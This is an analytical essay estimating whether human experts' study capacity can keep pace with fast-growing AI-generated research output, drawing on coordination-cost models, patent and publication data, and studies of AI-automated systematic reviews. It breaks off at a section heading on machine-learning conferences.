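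MacAskill and Moorhouse also include a less favorable calculation in a footnote, crediting the economist Phil Trammell with the idea. In it, AI systems do the easily divided tasks first, and each further doubling of effort adds the same fixed amount to the rate of progress. Ten million times as much effort then raises the rate only about 13-fold. If that increase took ten years, the rate of progress would grow by 29 percent a year while effort grew fivefold each year. They concede that their case for a century of progress in a decade would then no longer be clear.

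Research in mathematics and parts of computer science doesn't have to wait for measurements. DeBardeleben's example is the degree–diameter problem, which asks for the largest network in which each point has at most a given number of connections and any two points are at most a given number of steps apart. A public table lists the record for 126 combinations of these limits. By October 7, 2026, contributors had replaced records 192 times that year, across 80 of the 126 combinations. The table's history is incomplete, and DeBardeleben doesn't claim that AI caused the increase. There is also less to learn than the 192 new records suggest, since at least 112 of them had already been replaced by better ones, and one method may have produced many of them.

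DeBardeleben calls this change in what limits science the "scarcity inversion". When reasoning is easy to produce, measurements and well-supported conclusions become scarce. He argues that no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement that nobody has made, in answer to the objection that capable AI systems would also make checking easier because checking is mostly reasoning. His answer is right for a field like astronomy, but it gives little reason to expect a slowdown in pure mathematics.

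### What happened in 2025 and 2026

AI agents already do a large volume of work at AI companies. According to OpenAI figures that DeBardeleben cites, the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. That figure includes time spent on failed attempts, so it doesn't mean that agents did three times as much research as people, and a single ratio doesn't measure growth. OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter, but more computing power may explain part of that.

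Most of the evidence on speed concerns individual tasks. Hebenstreit and colleagues found that reported speed-ups tended to be either below 3-fold or very large. The largest came from automated systems working on narrow tasks. One system reportedly completed computational research projects in about 8 hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks. The gains were smaller for longer projects. A drug company reported finding a candidate for treating pulmonary fibrosis in 18 months instead of at least five or six years, more than a threefold gain.

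There is less evidence on quality, but it suggests that experts still have to select and correct much of what AI systems produce. DeBardeleben notes that experts corrected GPT-5's contributions to several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Experts also chose which hypotheses from Google's Co-Scientist to test in the laboratory. Automatic methods for ranking hypotheses were still unreliable when tested on published ones. Some of the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 may also contain errors. Counting every AI-written manuscript as a result will therefore overestimate F.

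Growth could accelerate if AI systems improved their successors quickly enough. Tadepalli models this with a fixed amount of computing power and a fixed number of human researchers. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI systems both become more efficient and learn new research tasks fast enough. Otherwise, either the tasks that only people can do limit progress, or the same computing power has to cover more tasks without enough gains in efficiency.

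The condition for efficiency is that doubling the total research input at least doubles the work AI systems do with the same computing power. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year in logarithms, by that of research staff at leading AI companies, 0.86. The ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. The corresponding ratio for learning new tasks is 3.45. When he varies all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49 percent of 200,000 simulated cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration, because the data are noisy and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

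The ratio also gives a reason to expect slower growth. The recent efficiency gains came while these companies' research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, a pace that can't last long. If staff grew by 20 percent a year and AI systems didn't make up the difference, the same ratio would give efficiency gains of only about 1.2-fold a year. If AI systems more than made up the difference, growth would speed up, and any estimate that assumes a constant growth rate would overestimate the understood share.

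### Low, middle and high growth rates

The table below gives three growth rates for F. The last column shows how quickly the ratio of study capacity to output would halve if the number of experts grew by 4.4 percent a year and nothing else changed.

| Case | Yearly growth in F | Doubling time of F | Halving time of K / F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3-fold | 2.6 years | 3.2 years |
| Middle | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 8 months |
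| High | 5-fold | 5 months | 5 months |

The low rate suits fields that depend on experiments. It is close to the 26 percent a year from a tenfold speed-up spread over a decade and to the 29 percent from Trammell's version of the model. A field that depends on a few large instruments could grow even more slowly.

The middle rate assumes that effort grows 8-fold a year and θ is 0.5. The 2026 data reasonably support the effort figure, but the value of θ is a guess from the middle of a wide range, so this rate is less certain than its place in the table suggests.

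The high rate, five-fold growth a year, suits mathematics and computing. It follows from 25-fold growth in effort with θ at 0.5, but 8-fold growth with θ slightly above 0.75 gives the same result, so the rate doesn't depend on the original estimate being right. Output could grow even faster for a year or two if companies moved a lot of computing power into research. Five-fold growth for a decade would multiply output almost ten million times, so extending the rate that far would require new evidence.

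The usual mistake is to put 25 into the formula as the growth rate of F, which treats growth in effort as growth in results. The estimate then gives the same growth for telescope astronomy as for graph theory. Using one average rate for all of science also hides the difference between fields. If half of today's machine results came from fields growing at the low rate and half from fields growing at the high rate, the fast fields would supply 98 percent of the results after three years. The total would then be almost useless for judging whether experts in a slower-growing field such as medicine were keeping up.

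## Subtracting the cost of coordinating specialists

Study capacity depends on how many experts there are and how they divide the work. In the example of 100 experts, they lose a quarter of their time to coordination (c = 0.25), and three people must understand each result (r = 3). If c stayed constant as a field grew, twice as many experts could understand twice as many results. But a growing field usually splits into narrower specialties, and the narrower a person's specialty, the more they depend on others to understand a whole result.

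### Why specialization stops

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how far workers specialize. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy 1994, first published 1992) argues that the cost of coordinating specialists usually stops them sooner. A large city has many pediatricians with the same skills, though the market is big enough for each to treat a different childhood disease. If they did, parents, who often don't know what is wrong with their child, would have to visit several doctors to find out. Historians who each studied only a few years of the past would know those years better, but would constantly have to consult each other about what came before and after.

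In their model, n people divide a job among themselves, and each person's net output is

y = A × H<sup>γ</sup> × n<sup>θ</sup> − λ × n<sup>β</sup>

The first term is what each person produces before coordination costs. It depends on technology (A) and general knowledge (H), and it rises with n because people in a larger team can each concentrate on fewer tasks. The second term is the coordination cost per person, which λ scales up or down. Since β is larger than θ, the cost eventually catches up with the gain. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the best team size:

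n* = (θ × A × H<sup>γ</sup> / (β × λ))<sup>1/(β − θ)</sup>

Growth in knowledge raises n*, and higher coordination costs lower it. Becker and Murphy use the growth of knowledge to explain why the share of physicians who were specialists rose from probably no more than 15 percent in the nineteenth century to over 75 percent in the United States when they wrote.

Suppose θ is 0.25, β is 1, λ is 0.0079 and A × H<sup>γ</sup> is 1. A person working alone produces 0.99. Each member of a team of 10 produces 1.70, and each member of a team of 100 produces 2.37, which is the maximum. In a team of 200, output per person falls to 2.18, so 200 people produce more as two separate teams of 100. Doubling the number of people then doubles total output, provided that no task requires specialists from both teams.

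At the best team size, coordination uses up a fraction θ/β of what people produce, or 25 percent here, regardless of λ. Halving λ would raise the best team size from 100 to 252 and net output per person by 26 percent, but people would specialize further until they were again losing 25 percent to coordination. This result depends on the particular form of the equation, but it suggests that c could stay constant even as coordination became easier, with the benefit appearing as shorter study time instead.

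### Brooks's law and the number of links

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explains in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why the work of coordinating people can grow faster than their number. If everyone on a project has to coordinate with everyone else, n people have n(n − 1)/2 links between them. Ten people have 45 links, 100 have 4,950 and 1,000 have 499,500. Training newcomers adds more work, in proportion to their number.

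This leads him to Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." In his example, three people have four months to do a job, but the first quarter of it takes them two months. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them, and the team must divide the work again. At the end of that month the project is as late as it would have been without the newcomers.

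Brooks calls his law an outrageous oversimplification, and it applies only partly to science. A scientific field has no deadline, and people who stay for decades make up for the time spent training them. But even after training, people must keep communicating with each other unless they can divide the work into independent parts, as they can when picking cotton.

A hierarchy removes most of the links. Suppose 1,000 people form 100 groups of ten. One person from each group joins one of ten second-level groups, and one person from each of those joins a final group of ten. People coordinate only within their groups, so they need 4,995 links instead of 499,500. But a message between two specialists may now pass through four other people. Any of them could leave out an important detail, and perhaps nobody will notice that two distant pieces of work are related.

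Standard interfaces also reduce the links, by letting people use each other's work without learning how it was done. A mathematician can apply a theorem after reading only its statement. But people lose anything the interface doesn't specify. The managers of OS/360 limited how much memory each part of the system could occupy. According to *The Mythical Man-Month*, programmers met the limits by leaving pieces of their programs on disk until needed, or by moving data into memory that belonged to someone else. Few of them had been thinking about the whole system, and a simulation showed one version processing only five program statements a minute.

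### The burden of knowledge

Coordination also becomes more important over time because each person can learn a smaller share of a field's knowledge. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who developed the growth model) coined the term "burden of knowledge" for the growing amount a newcomer must learn before reaching the edge of a field. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), he studied 2.1 million U.S. patents from 1975 to 1999 and found birth dates for about 55,000 inventors on a public records website.

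The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33 over the period. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The chance that a solo inventor would switch technical fields for their next patent fell by about 6 percent per decade. This measure covers only solo inventors because a narrow specialist can still move between fields as part of a team. The age figures are less reliable than the others because the inventors with known birth dates were not a random sample.

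To compare fields, he counted the patents that each patent cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields with more of this earlier work, teams were larger and solo inventors switched fields less often. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41. Yet in 31 of 36 categories, people made their first invention at an average age of about 29. His explanation is that few people would choose a field that required many more years of study for the same income, so people in fields with more to learn specialize more narrowly.

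In his model, the cost of an education is (b × D)<sup>ε</sup>, where D is the depth of knowledge in a field and b is the breadth a person covers. If D doubles and people spend no longer on their education, b must halve, and the field needs twice as many specialists to cover it once. Part of the growth in N therefore maintains existing coverage and adds no capacity for new results. This part seems small. If the 6 percent decline in switching reflected an equal decline in breadth, a field would need about 6 percent more specialists each decade, while the number of researchers has recently grown by more than 50 percent per decade.

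Longer training also shortens careers. Benjamin Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, finds that innovators don't make up for a later start by being more productive after early middle age. If the starting age rises by 0.66 years per decade, a 35-year career would lose about 2 percent of its length each decade.

Scientific papers show the same move toward teamwork. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Expensive equipment can't be the only cause, since the average also rose in mathematics, from 1.22 to 1.84, and the share of social science papers with more than one author rose from 17.5 to 51.5 percent. If the expert time needed to understand a result grew as fast as the number of authors per science and engineering paper, about 1.4 percent a year, study capacity would grow by 3.0 percent a year instead of 4.4. That difference matters little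 if output doubles every year.

### A field of 10, 100 or 1,000 specialists

To see where adding people stops helping, suppose each specialist has 200 hours a year for new results and needs 2 of those hours to keep up with each neighboring specialty. Each result takes 50 hours from each of three people. If ten specialists all keep up with one another, each spends 18 hours doing so. That leaves the group 1,820 hours, enough for 12 results.

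If everyone in a field of n specialists keeps up with everyone else, together they have n × (202 − 2n) hours left for study. That total peaks at 5,100 hours, enough for 34 results, when there are about 50 specialists. With 100 specialists, each has only 2 hours left, and the whole field has time for one result. With 1,000, nobody could keep up even by doing nothing else.

The larger fields therefore need generalists. Suppose specialists form groups of ten, and each group has a generalist who spends 10 hours a year with each member. A specialist now spends 28 hours on coordination and has 172 left. In the field of 1,000, the 100 generalists form ten groups of their own, each with a senior generalist. The ten generalists at the top of either field spend 100 hours on the people below them and 18 on each other, which leaves each of them 82 hours for results that combine specialties from distant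 parts of the field. If each result takes two of them 10 hours each, the ten can handle 41 a year.

The table assumes that half of the results that specialists have time for stay within one group of ten and half combine distant specialties.

| Specialists | Generalists | Understood results within one group | Understood results combining distant specialties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
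| 100 | 10 | 57 | 41 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 573 | 41 | 614 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 specialists raises the total about sixfold, but the number of results that combine distant specialties stays at 41. Adding generalists at the top would help only up to a point, because each would have to keep up with all the others. About 25 generalists could handle 65 results a year, and a larger group would handle fewer.

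Both larger fields lose about 22 percent of their total hours to coordination, counting all the generalists' time. With c = 0.22, the formula implies that the field of 1,000 could understand 1,147 results, nearly twice the number in the table. So an estimate requires both c and the proportion of results that combine distant specialties. That proportion may be lower in pure mathematics than in climate science.

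### Crowded topics

The example also assumes that experts spread themselves evenly across topics, but they often prefer popular ones. In Benjamin Jones's model, people in a crowded specialty duplicate each other's ideas and earn less, which gives newcomers a reason to go elsewhere. Whether they do depends on what scientists are rewarded for.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined whether scientists who use AI work on a narrower range of topics. The latest version covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified the papers by their titles and abstracts and identified 310,957 that used AI, or 0.75 percent of the total. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts, with an F1 score (a measure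 that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases) of 0.875 out of 1.

Another model placed each paper in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. The researchers measured the diameter of the region that a sample of papers covered. The median diameter was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of the over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite each other. Hao and colleagues use the term "lonely crowds" for this pattern, in which many people work on a popular topic without engaging with one another and sometimes do overlapping work. AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful and had almost no relation to a topic's funding or earlier impact.

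A diameter 4.63 percent smaller doesn't mean that scientists dropped 4.63 percent of topics, and comparing AI papers with other papers can't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Hao and colleagues also say that they can't fully establish causation, and most of their data predate large language models. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) considers the overall effect on creativity ambiguous in theory, because AI may make it easier to search close to existing knowledge but discourage more distant searches. Still, the incentive to crowd looks real. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, though some of them might have done better even without it.

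Crowding lowers the understood share because readers beyond the required three add nothing to it. Among the AI papers, 22 percent received 80 percent of the citations. Suppose reading followed the same pattern in the field of 100 experts, who have time for 300 readings of 100 results. The 22 most popular results would get 240 of the readings. The remaining 60 could give three readers each to at most 20 other results, so the experts would understand at most 42 results, compared with about 58 if they chose at random. Scientists read papers they never cite, so actual reading may be less concentrated.

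### Whether AI makes coordination cheaper

Better search, automatic translation and AI assistants could reduce the time needed to keep up with another specialty. An assistant that explains topology to an analyst in the analyst's own terms might save both people an hour-long lecture. In the field of 1,000 specialists, halving every coordination cost would raise the number of results combining distant specialties from 41 to 141, because generalists would have more free time and need less of it for each result. The total number of results would rise by 24 percent. This is a strong reply where coordination is the main limit, but the gain happens only once. If the number of results combining distant specialties doubled every year, it would grow by as much in less than two years.

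The evidence that AI has already lowered these costs is weak. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had on average 1.33 fewer members, or 19 percent fewer. A team of average size would have 13 links between members instead of 20. But in Becker and Murphy's model, cheaper coordination makes teams larger. Smaller teams suggest instead that AI did work that people used to do. Most of the difference was in junior scientists, who averaged 1.99 per team instead of 2.89, while established scientists averaged 3.58 instead of 4.01. Such teams spend less time on coordination, but fewer people understand each result when it appears, and fewer juniors learn the specialty.

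Specialists could provide better evidence by recording how they spend their time before and after they start using AI assistants, and whether anyone can still explain how the pieces of a result fit together.

### Estimating c and r

The available figures for c come mostly from programmers in the 1960s. Charles Portman, a manager at the computer company ICL, found that his teams took about twice as long as they had estimated. Their daily logs showed that they spent only half the working week on programming and debugging. The other half included meetings and paperwork, but also sickness, broken machines and unrelated jobs, so coordination took less than half of their time.

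Joel Aron of IBM compared nine large systems and found that programmers wrote about 10,000 instructions a year where their parts had very few interactions, 5,000 where they had some, and 1,500 where they had many. If coordination caused the whole difference, c would be 0.5 for systems with some interactions and 0.85 for those with many. But Brooks attributes much of the variation in such figures to the difficulty of the programs. He also cites data in which effort grew with program size to the power of 1.5, so twice the effort produced a program only 1.6 times as large. Even programmers working alone needed more than twice as long for a program twice the size, so coordination can't be the only reason effort grew faster than size.

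A range of 0.2 to 0.5 for c seems reasonable until someone collects better data. An analyst could ask a sample of specialists to log their time on new results for a few weeks, recording study and coordination separately. Sick days and teaching shouldn't count toward c, because h already excludes them.

The choice of r depends on how much risk of losing a result is acceptable. It takes eight years to turn a graduate into an independent researcher. If 3 percent of experts leave each year, each expert has a 22 percent chance of leaving in that time. A result that only one person understands therefore has a 22 percent chance of being lost before a replacement is ready. The chance falls to about 5 percent with two people and 1 percent with three, so three is a sensible minimum. This calculation assumes that people leave independently, so a field whose experts are all about to retire would need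 a higher r.

The usual mistake is to multiply what one expert can understand by the number of experts, N. One expert with 200 hours can study four results a year, so this method implies that the 1,110 people in the largest field above can understand 4,440, about seven times the 614 in the table. Brooks describes the same error in software, where managers multiply people by months to predict progress, although that figure measures only cost. The error is clear because the estimate stays the same even if every expert is assigned to the same topic.

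## Adding what theories, textbooks and reviews save

In the examples so far, study time, q, has stayed at 50 hours per result. Scientists can lower it through consolidation, replacing many separate results with a theory, textbook or review that takes less time to learn. An analyst can measure the saving by comparing the hours an expert needs to learn the same results with and without the consolidation. The hours experts spend writing it count against the saving, because they could have spent them studying new results.

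### Theories and textbooks

A theory can save time by letting people derive results instead of learning each one separately. Suppose 40 results take 50 hours each to learn, or 2,000 hours in all. A theory that takes 200 hours to learn and lets an expert derive each result in 5 hours cuts the total to 200 + 40 × 5 = 400 hours, so q falls from 50 hours to 10. If the theory covered only four results, an expert would need 220 hours with it and 200 without it.

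Definitions save space in a similar way. Aksenov and colleagues found that in Mathlib, each additional layer of definitions roughly doubles an entry's fully expanded length. One entry on vector bundles is 7 tokens long as written and about 10<sup>48</sup> terms long when expanded. This ratio greatly overstates the saving in study time, because nobody would read the expanded version, and a reader of the 7 tokens must already know the definitions behind them.

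A textbook saves time by leaving out dead ends and putting results in an order that is easier to learn. In the degree–diameter problem, better records soon replaced at least 112 of the 192 new ones from 2026, so a textbook would have to cover at most 80. If each record took an hour to learn, readers would need at most 80 hours instead of 192. Suppose the 80 records came from ten methods that take three hours each to learn, and a reader who knows the method can learn a record in 15 minutes. Readers of a textbook organized by method would then need 30 + 20 = 50 hours.

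People who learn only from this textbook don't understand the 112 records it leaves out. An analyst should remove those records from output or count them as not understood.

A theory's saving is also easy to count twice. If experts can derive 40 claims from a theory with almost no further study, the rule for distinct results already counts those claims as one result. This lowers output, F, so q should not be lowered for the same reason.

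### Reviews

A systematic review collects all the studies of one question that meet stated criteria and assesses their quality. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the studies' numbers into one estimate. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) examined 100 such reviews of medical treatments, which had a median of 13 studies and 2,663 participants per review.

Suppose a doctor needs two hours to read each of the 13 studies and three hours to read the review. The review then saves each reader 26 − 3 = 23 hours. Bullers, Howard and colleagues cite an estimate by Allen and Olkin that a meta-analysis takes 1,139 hours on average, with a range of 25 to 2,518. An average meta-analysis would therefore save time overall only if at least about 50 people read it who would otherwise have read all 13 studies. If only three people needed to understand the studies, the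 review would save them 69 hours, about a sixteenth of the time it took to produce. Reviews are therefore worth the time for treatments that thousands of doctors use, but not for results that only a few specialists will ever study.

### Whether science gets easier to learn

In *Mathematical Problems*, Hilbert (1900) asked whether mathematics would become too large for one person to know all its branches. He thought not, because every real advance brings "sharper tools and simpler methods" that make earlier theories easier to understand and replace more complicated work. One of his examples was the calculus of variations, which looks for the curve or surface that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible. Karl Weierstrass gave the subject a new foundation, which let mathematicians skip a class of difficult calculations. Hilbert gave no figures for the time this saved.

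The biologist Peter Medawar similarly argued that as any science matures, scientists have fewer facts to learn because theories absorb them. But sciences mature at different rates, so a saving measured in chemistry may not apply to psychology. According to Asimov Press's *What Makes a Mature Science*, chemistry has worked out its basic entities and rules, biology has done so only in some areas, and psychology is further behind.

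Even so, the age at which inventors receive their first patent has risen, which suggests that training has become longer. Hilbert and Medawar could still be right about simplification. If the number of results a newcomer must know doubles while better methods cut the time needed to learn each one by 40 percent, total study time still rises by 20 percent. Theories probably do save time, but not enough to offset the growth in what there is to learn.

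### Knowledge with no short description

Some knowledge can't be shortened much by any theory. Computer scientists measure how compressible a sequence is by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones. The shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the list of results, because there are too few short programs to print all the possible lists. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten binary digits. A list of which species live on which islands is probably in between, since a theory of migration would explain some entries but not all.

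Aksenov and colleagues compare two simple models of mathematics. In one, the order of symbols doesn't matter, and a few names such as "ten", "hundred" and "thousand" shorten expressions enormously. In the other, order matters, and even a fairly large set of names shortens most sequences only by a constant factor. Mathlib behaves like the first model. They conclude that the mathematics people value is a tiny and unusually compressible part of all formally provable mathematics. But people chose what went into Mathlib, so its compressibility doesn't guarantee that AI systems will produce mathematics of the same kind.

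*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* argues that they will have to, because even AI agents a billion times faster than people could not handle a proof with 10<sup>100</sup> steps. The argument holds for proofs that long, but machines can easily handle many far shorter proofs that are still impractical for people to read. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 14 years of full-time work to read a proof of ten million lines.

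### How late reviews arrive and how soon they age

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, tracked reviews by Cochrane, an organization known for strict standards in medicine. The median time from a published plan to a finished review was 25.7 months, and only 72 percent of plans led to a review. Bugajska, Hild and colleagues (2025), in *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*, found that reviews of animal studies took less time, with a median of 11.5 months from start to journal submission, though this was longer than the expected 6.8.

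Much of the work in a systematic review is finding the right studies. In *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (2017), reviews had five authors on average and used about 3 percent of the papers their searches found. At that rate, a review of 13 studies requires screening roughly 440 papers.

Half of the 100 reviews in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* needed updating within 5.5 years. New evidence had made 23 percent out of date within two years and 7 percent by the time they were published, though the researchers made these judgments without specialists in each topic. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* reports that reviews stay current for just under three years in fields that publish a lot. It describes a review on animal models of nerve pain for which an updated search, three years after the original, found 11,000 new papers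 to screen.

Authors often don't update their reviews. Li and colleagues found that 64 percent of Cochrane reviews had never been updated, and that the rest had gone a median of 57.2 months between updates. Some of the reviews that were never updated may still be current because nobody has published important new evidence.

Keeping reviews current can take up most of a field's study time. If half of all reviews need updating within 5.5 years, about 12 percent need it each year. An update can take as much work as the original review. If every update did, the field of 100 experts would have to spend about 13,700 of its 15,000 study hours a year to keep 100 reviews current.

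Delays also matter more when output grows quickly. A review that takes 25.7 months to write leaves out most of the results that appear during that time. If output has always grown 1.3-fold a year, 57 percent of all results are old enough for such a review to cover, compared with only 11 percent if it has always grown 2.8-fold a year.

### Reviews written by AI

AI could remove much of this delay. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a 2025 preprint, describes a system called otto-SR. It kept 96.7 percent of the studies that belonged in a review, compared with 81.7 percent for human researchers with graduate-level training, and rejected irrelevant ones about as well as they did. It extracted data from studies with 93.1 percent accuracy, compared with 79.7 percent for the humans. When the researchers used it to redo 12 Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies,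 compared with 64 in the original reviews.

The work on the 12 reviews took two days, according to a *Nature* article quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*. *Why can’t epidemiology be automated (yet)?* equates this to 12 years of work, assuming one year per review. At Allen and Olkin's average of 1,139 hours each, the reviews would take less than seven years of full-time work. Even that overstates the time saved, because otto-SR did only part of the job. Justin Clark of Bond University told *Nature* that the system performed only two of the big tasks. The preprint's abstract now includes a third, judging studies' risk of bias, but people still had to check discrepancies.

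Results from other models show a trade-off between saving work and missing studies. In 2026, *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on titles and abstracts from five review projects. The models cut screening work by 62 to 99 percent, but the one that saved the most work missed 11 to 23 percent of the eligible studies. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, found that reports of good performance rarely came with safeguards that others could verify.

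All these figures concern the work of producing a review. A doctor needs just as long to read a review written in two days as one written in two years. Reducing the work of production still helps, because a review no longer needs 50 readers to be worthwhile. In the example with 13 studies, a review could be worth producing for only three specialists. Each would spend 3 hours reading it instead of 26 hours reading the studies, which cuts q from two hours per study to 14 minutes.

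This saving counts only if readers can challenge what they read, and a summary can easily leave out what they need to do so. Additional studies and corrected data from otto-SR, which people had checked, made the findings of two Cochrane reviews statistically significant and those of a third no longer significant. Someone who had read only the original reviews could have explained their conclusions correctly without suspecting that eligible studies were missing.

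In *Should we use large language models to perform systematic reviews?*, Chan, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out that people learn to judge evidence by writing reviews, and that relying too much on AI may weaken this skill. The concern is plausible, but they don't measure the effect.

An analyst could test AI-written reviews by giving one group of specialists a review and another group the original studies, then recording how long each group takes. Both groups would then explain the finding without AI, spot a study that should have been excluded, and say how the conclusion would change without the largest study. If the specialists with the review spend three hours each and only half of them pass, the review takes six hours of study for each person who understands the finding.

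The usual mistake is to count a faster way of writing reviews as a reduction in q. An analyst can detect it by checking whether anyone timed the readers. If nobody did, the saving should be counted as writing time.

### How fast study time would have to fall

For the understood share to stay constant below 100 percent, study capacity must grow exactly as fast as output. If h, c and r don't change, study capacity is proportional to N / q, so q must fall at the rate of the growth gap before any consolidation. As a percentage,

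required yearly fall in q = 1 − (growth factor of N / growth factor of F)

In the table, machine output grows at each of the three rates, the number of experts grows by an assumed 4.4 percent a year, and study time starts at 50 hours.

| Case | Yearly growth in F | Required yearly fall in q | q after 5 years | q after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3-fold | 20% | 17 hours | 5.6 hours |
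| Middle | 2.8-fold | 63% | 22 minutes | 9 seconds |
| High | 5-fold | 79% | 71 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

The past gives little reason to expect q to fall even at the low rate. Human science has not needed a steady fall in q, because the number of authors grew about as fast as the number of papers. Study time may not have fallen at all for experts who already know the definitions, since the typical Mathlib entry stays at about 50 to 120 tokens however many layers it builds on.

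Reviews have become faster to produce, though the comparison is indirect. *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* gives a median time from search to publication of 14 months in 2008 and 8 months in 2013, a fall of about 11 percent a year, but the two medians come from different studies. In *Assessment of publication time in Campbell Systematic Reviews*, the median fell from 34 months in 2003–2006 to between 17 and 21 months in 2007–2023, which looks more like a single improvement than a steady one. However, the paper's overall median of 2.4 years (about 29 months) is hard to reconcile with those figures.

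If q fell by 11 percent a year, the time K / F takes to halve would rise from 3.2 to 6.5 years in the low case, but only from 8.4 to 9.5 months in the middle case.

Consolidation often comes in jumps, so a more realistic measure may be how often a field would need a theory that cuts study time tenfold. In the low case it would need one every 10.5 years, which might be possible for a while in a young science that is still finding its basic theories. In the middle case it would need one every 28 months, and a single Cochrane review takes nearly that long to finish.

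## Checking the estimate against today's scientific literature

The existing scientific literature is a useful first test of the formula because people wrote nearly all of it and figures exist for both papers and researchers. We can also use it to check whether study capacity already fell short before AI systems began producing their own results.

### Medical trials

In 1979, when Archie Cochrane complained that the medical profession had no critical summary of all relevant trials, about 14 reports of clinical trials appeared each day. Bastian, Glasziou and Chalmers (2010), in *Seventy-Five Trials and Eleven Systematic Reviews a Day*, put the number at 75 three decades later, an increase of about 6 percent a year. They call their figures illustrative because no single database lists every trial.

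At two hours per trial, a doctor would need to read for 150 hours a day to keep up. But no doctor has to follow all of medicine. If we divide medicine into 100 equal specialties, each produces about 270 trials a year, which would take about 550 hours to read. Each also produces about 40 systematic reviews a year, which would take 120 hours at three hours each. In 2010, a specialist with 200 hours a year for reading could have kept up with the reviews but not with the trials.

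That is no longer possible. *Epistemonikos*, which describes a database of systematic reviews, estimates that 104 reviews relevant to health decisions appear each day. By the same arithmetic, a specialist would need more than 1,100 hours a year to read the reviews alone. The two counts used different methods, which may explain part of the ninefold increase. Reviews also don't save as much reading as their number suggests. Bastian and colleagues found that many reviews overlapped while most trials had never been included in one, and that reviews were often longer than all the trial reports they covered combined.

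The understood share requires much less work from doctors, because only three of them have to understand each trial. Even at 50 hours per doctor for each trial, 27,000 trials a year would take 4.1 million hours. About 27,000 doctors could supply that if each had 150 hours a year left after coordination. The world has millions of doctors, so the profession as a whole has plenty of time even if every individual doctor is far behind.

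### Papers and researchers since 2016

*The strain on scientific publishing*, by Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues (2024), is the best-known recent study of overload across all of science. They counted articles in journals that both Scopus and the Web of Science index. The number rose 47 percent, from about 1.92 million in 2016 to 2.82 million in 2022. That is 6.6 percent a year, although the article gives 5.6 percent, which would produce a rise of only 39 percent.

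They conclude that publication growth has outpaced "the limited growth—if any" in the number of working scientists, so each scientist has far more writing, reviewing and editing to do. They mainly compare publication growth with the number of new PhDs in OECD countries. But the number of scientists can keep rising even if the number of new PhDs each year stays flat. The newer UN figures, with growth of 4.4 percent a year, imply about 30 percent more researchers over the same six years. Papers per researcher then rose by about 13 percent, much less than the 47 percent growth in papers.

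Publishers' policies also contributed to the growth in papers. The publisher MDPI accounted for about 27 percent of the increase. In 2022 it published 88 percent of its articles in special issues, for which editors invite submissions, and it took an average of 37 days from submission to acceptance, compared with more than 130 at several other large publishers. Hanson and colleagues found that at MDPI and Hindawi, journals with more special-issue articles rejected fewer submissions. If many of the additional papers repeat or barely extend earlier ones, the number of distinct results grew more slowly than the number of papers.

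The assumptions from the 100-expert field give a study capacity of one paper a year per researcher. In 2022 there were about 11.5 million researchers and 2.82 million new papers, so capacity was about four times output. Output was growing only 2 percentage points a year faster than the number of researchers, and at that rate the spare capacity would last more than 60 years.

This result depends heavily on who counts as an expert. If only a quarter of researchers could judge new results in some specialty, capacity would only just match output. Some specialties are already short of readers, which the total doesn't show. But the estimate suggests that human science as a whole was not far beyond its study capacity in 2022, even on fairly demanding assumptions about study time.

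Peer review takes up little of researchers' available time. *Peer Review at Capacity* (Moreno, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers spent more than 100 million hours on it in 2020, or about ten hours each. Moreno edits the *Journal of Complex Networks* and has trouble finding reviewers, but he attributes this to how the work is distributed. He cites a study of biomedicine which found that total reviewing capacity could exceed demand under several assumptions, and that 20 percent of researchers did between 69 and 94 percent of the reviewing. If those proportions held in all fields, the busiest fifth would average 33 to 45 hours of reviewing a year and everyone else less than four.

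Moreno also says that work is wasted when a journal rejects a paper and the authors submit it elsewhere, because the first reports often disappear and new reviewers start again. Jeannot lists the collapse of peer evaluation among the risks of AI-driven research. Moreno, writing in August 2026, thought this had not happened yet, but that parts of the system were close to their limits.

### Machine-learning conferences

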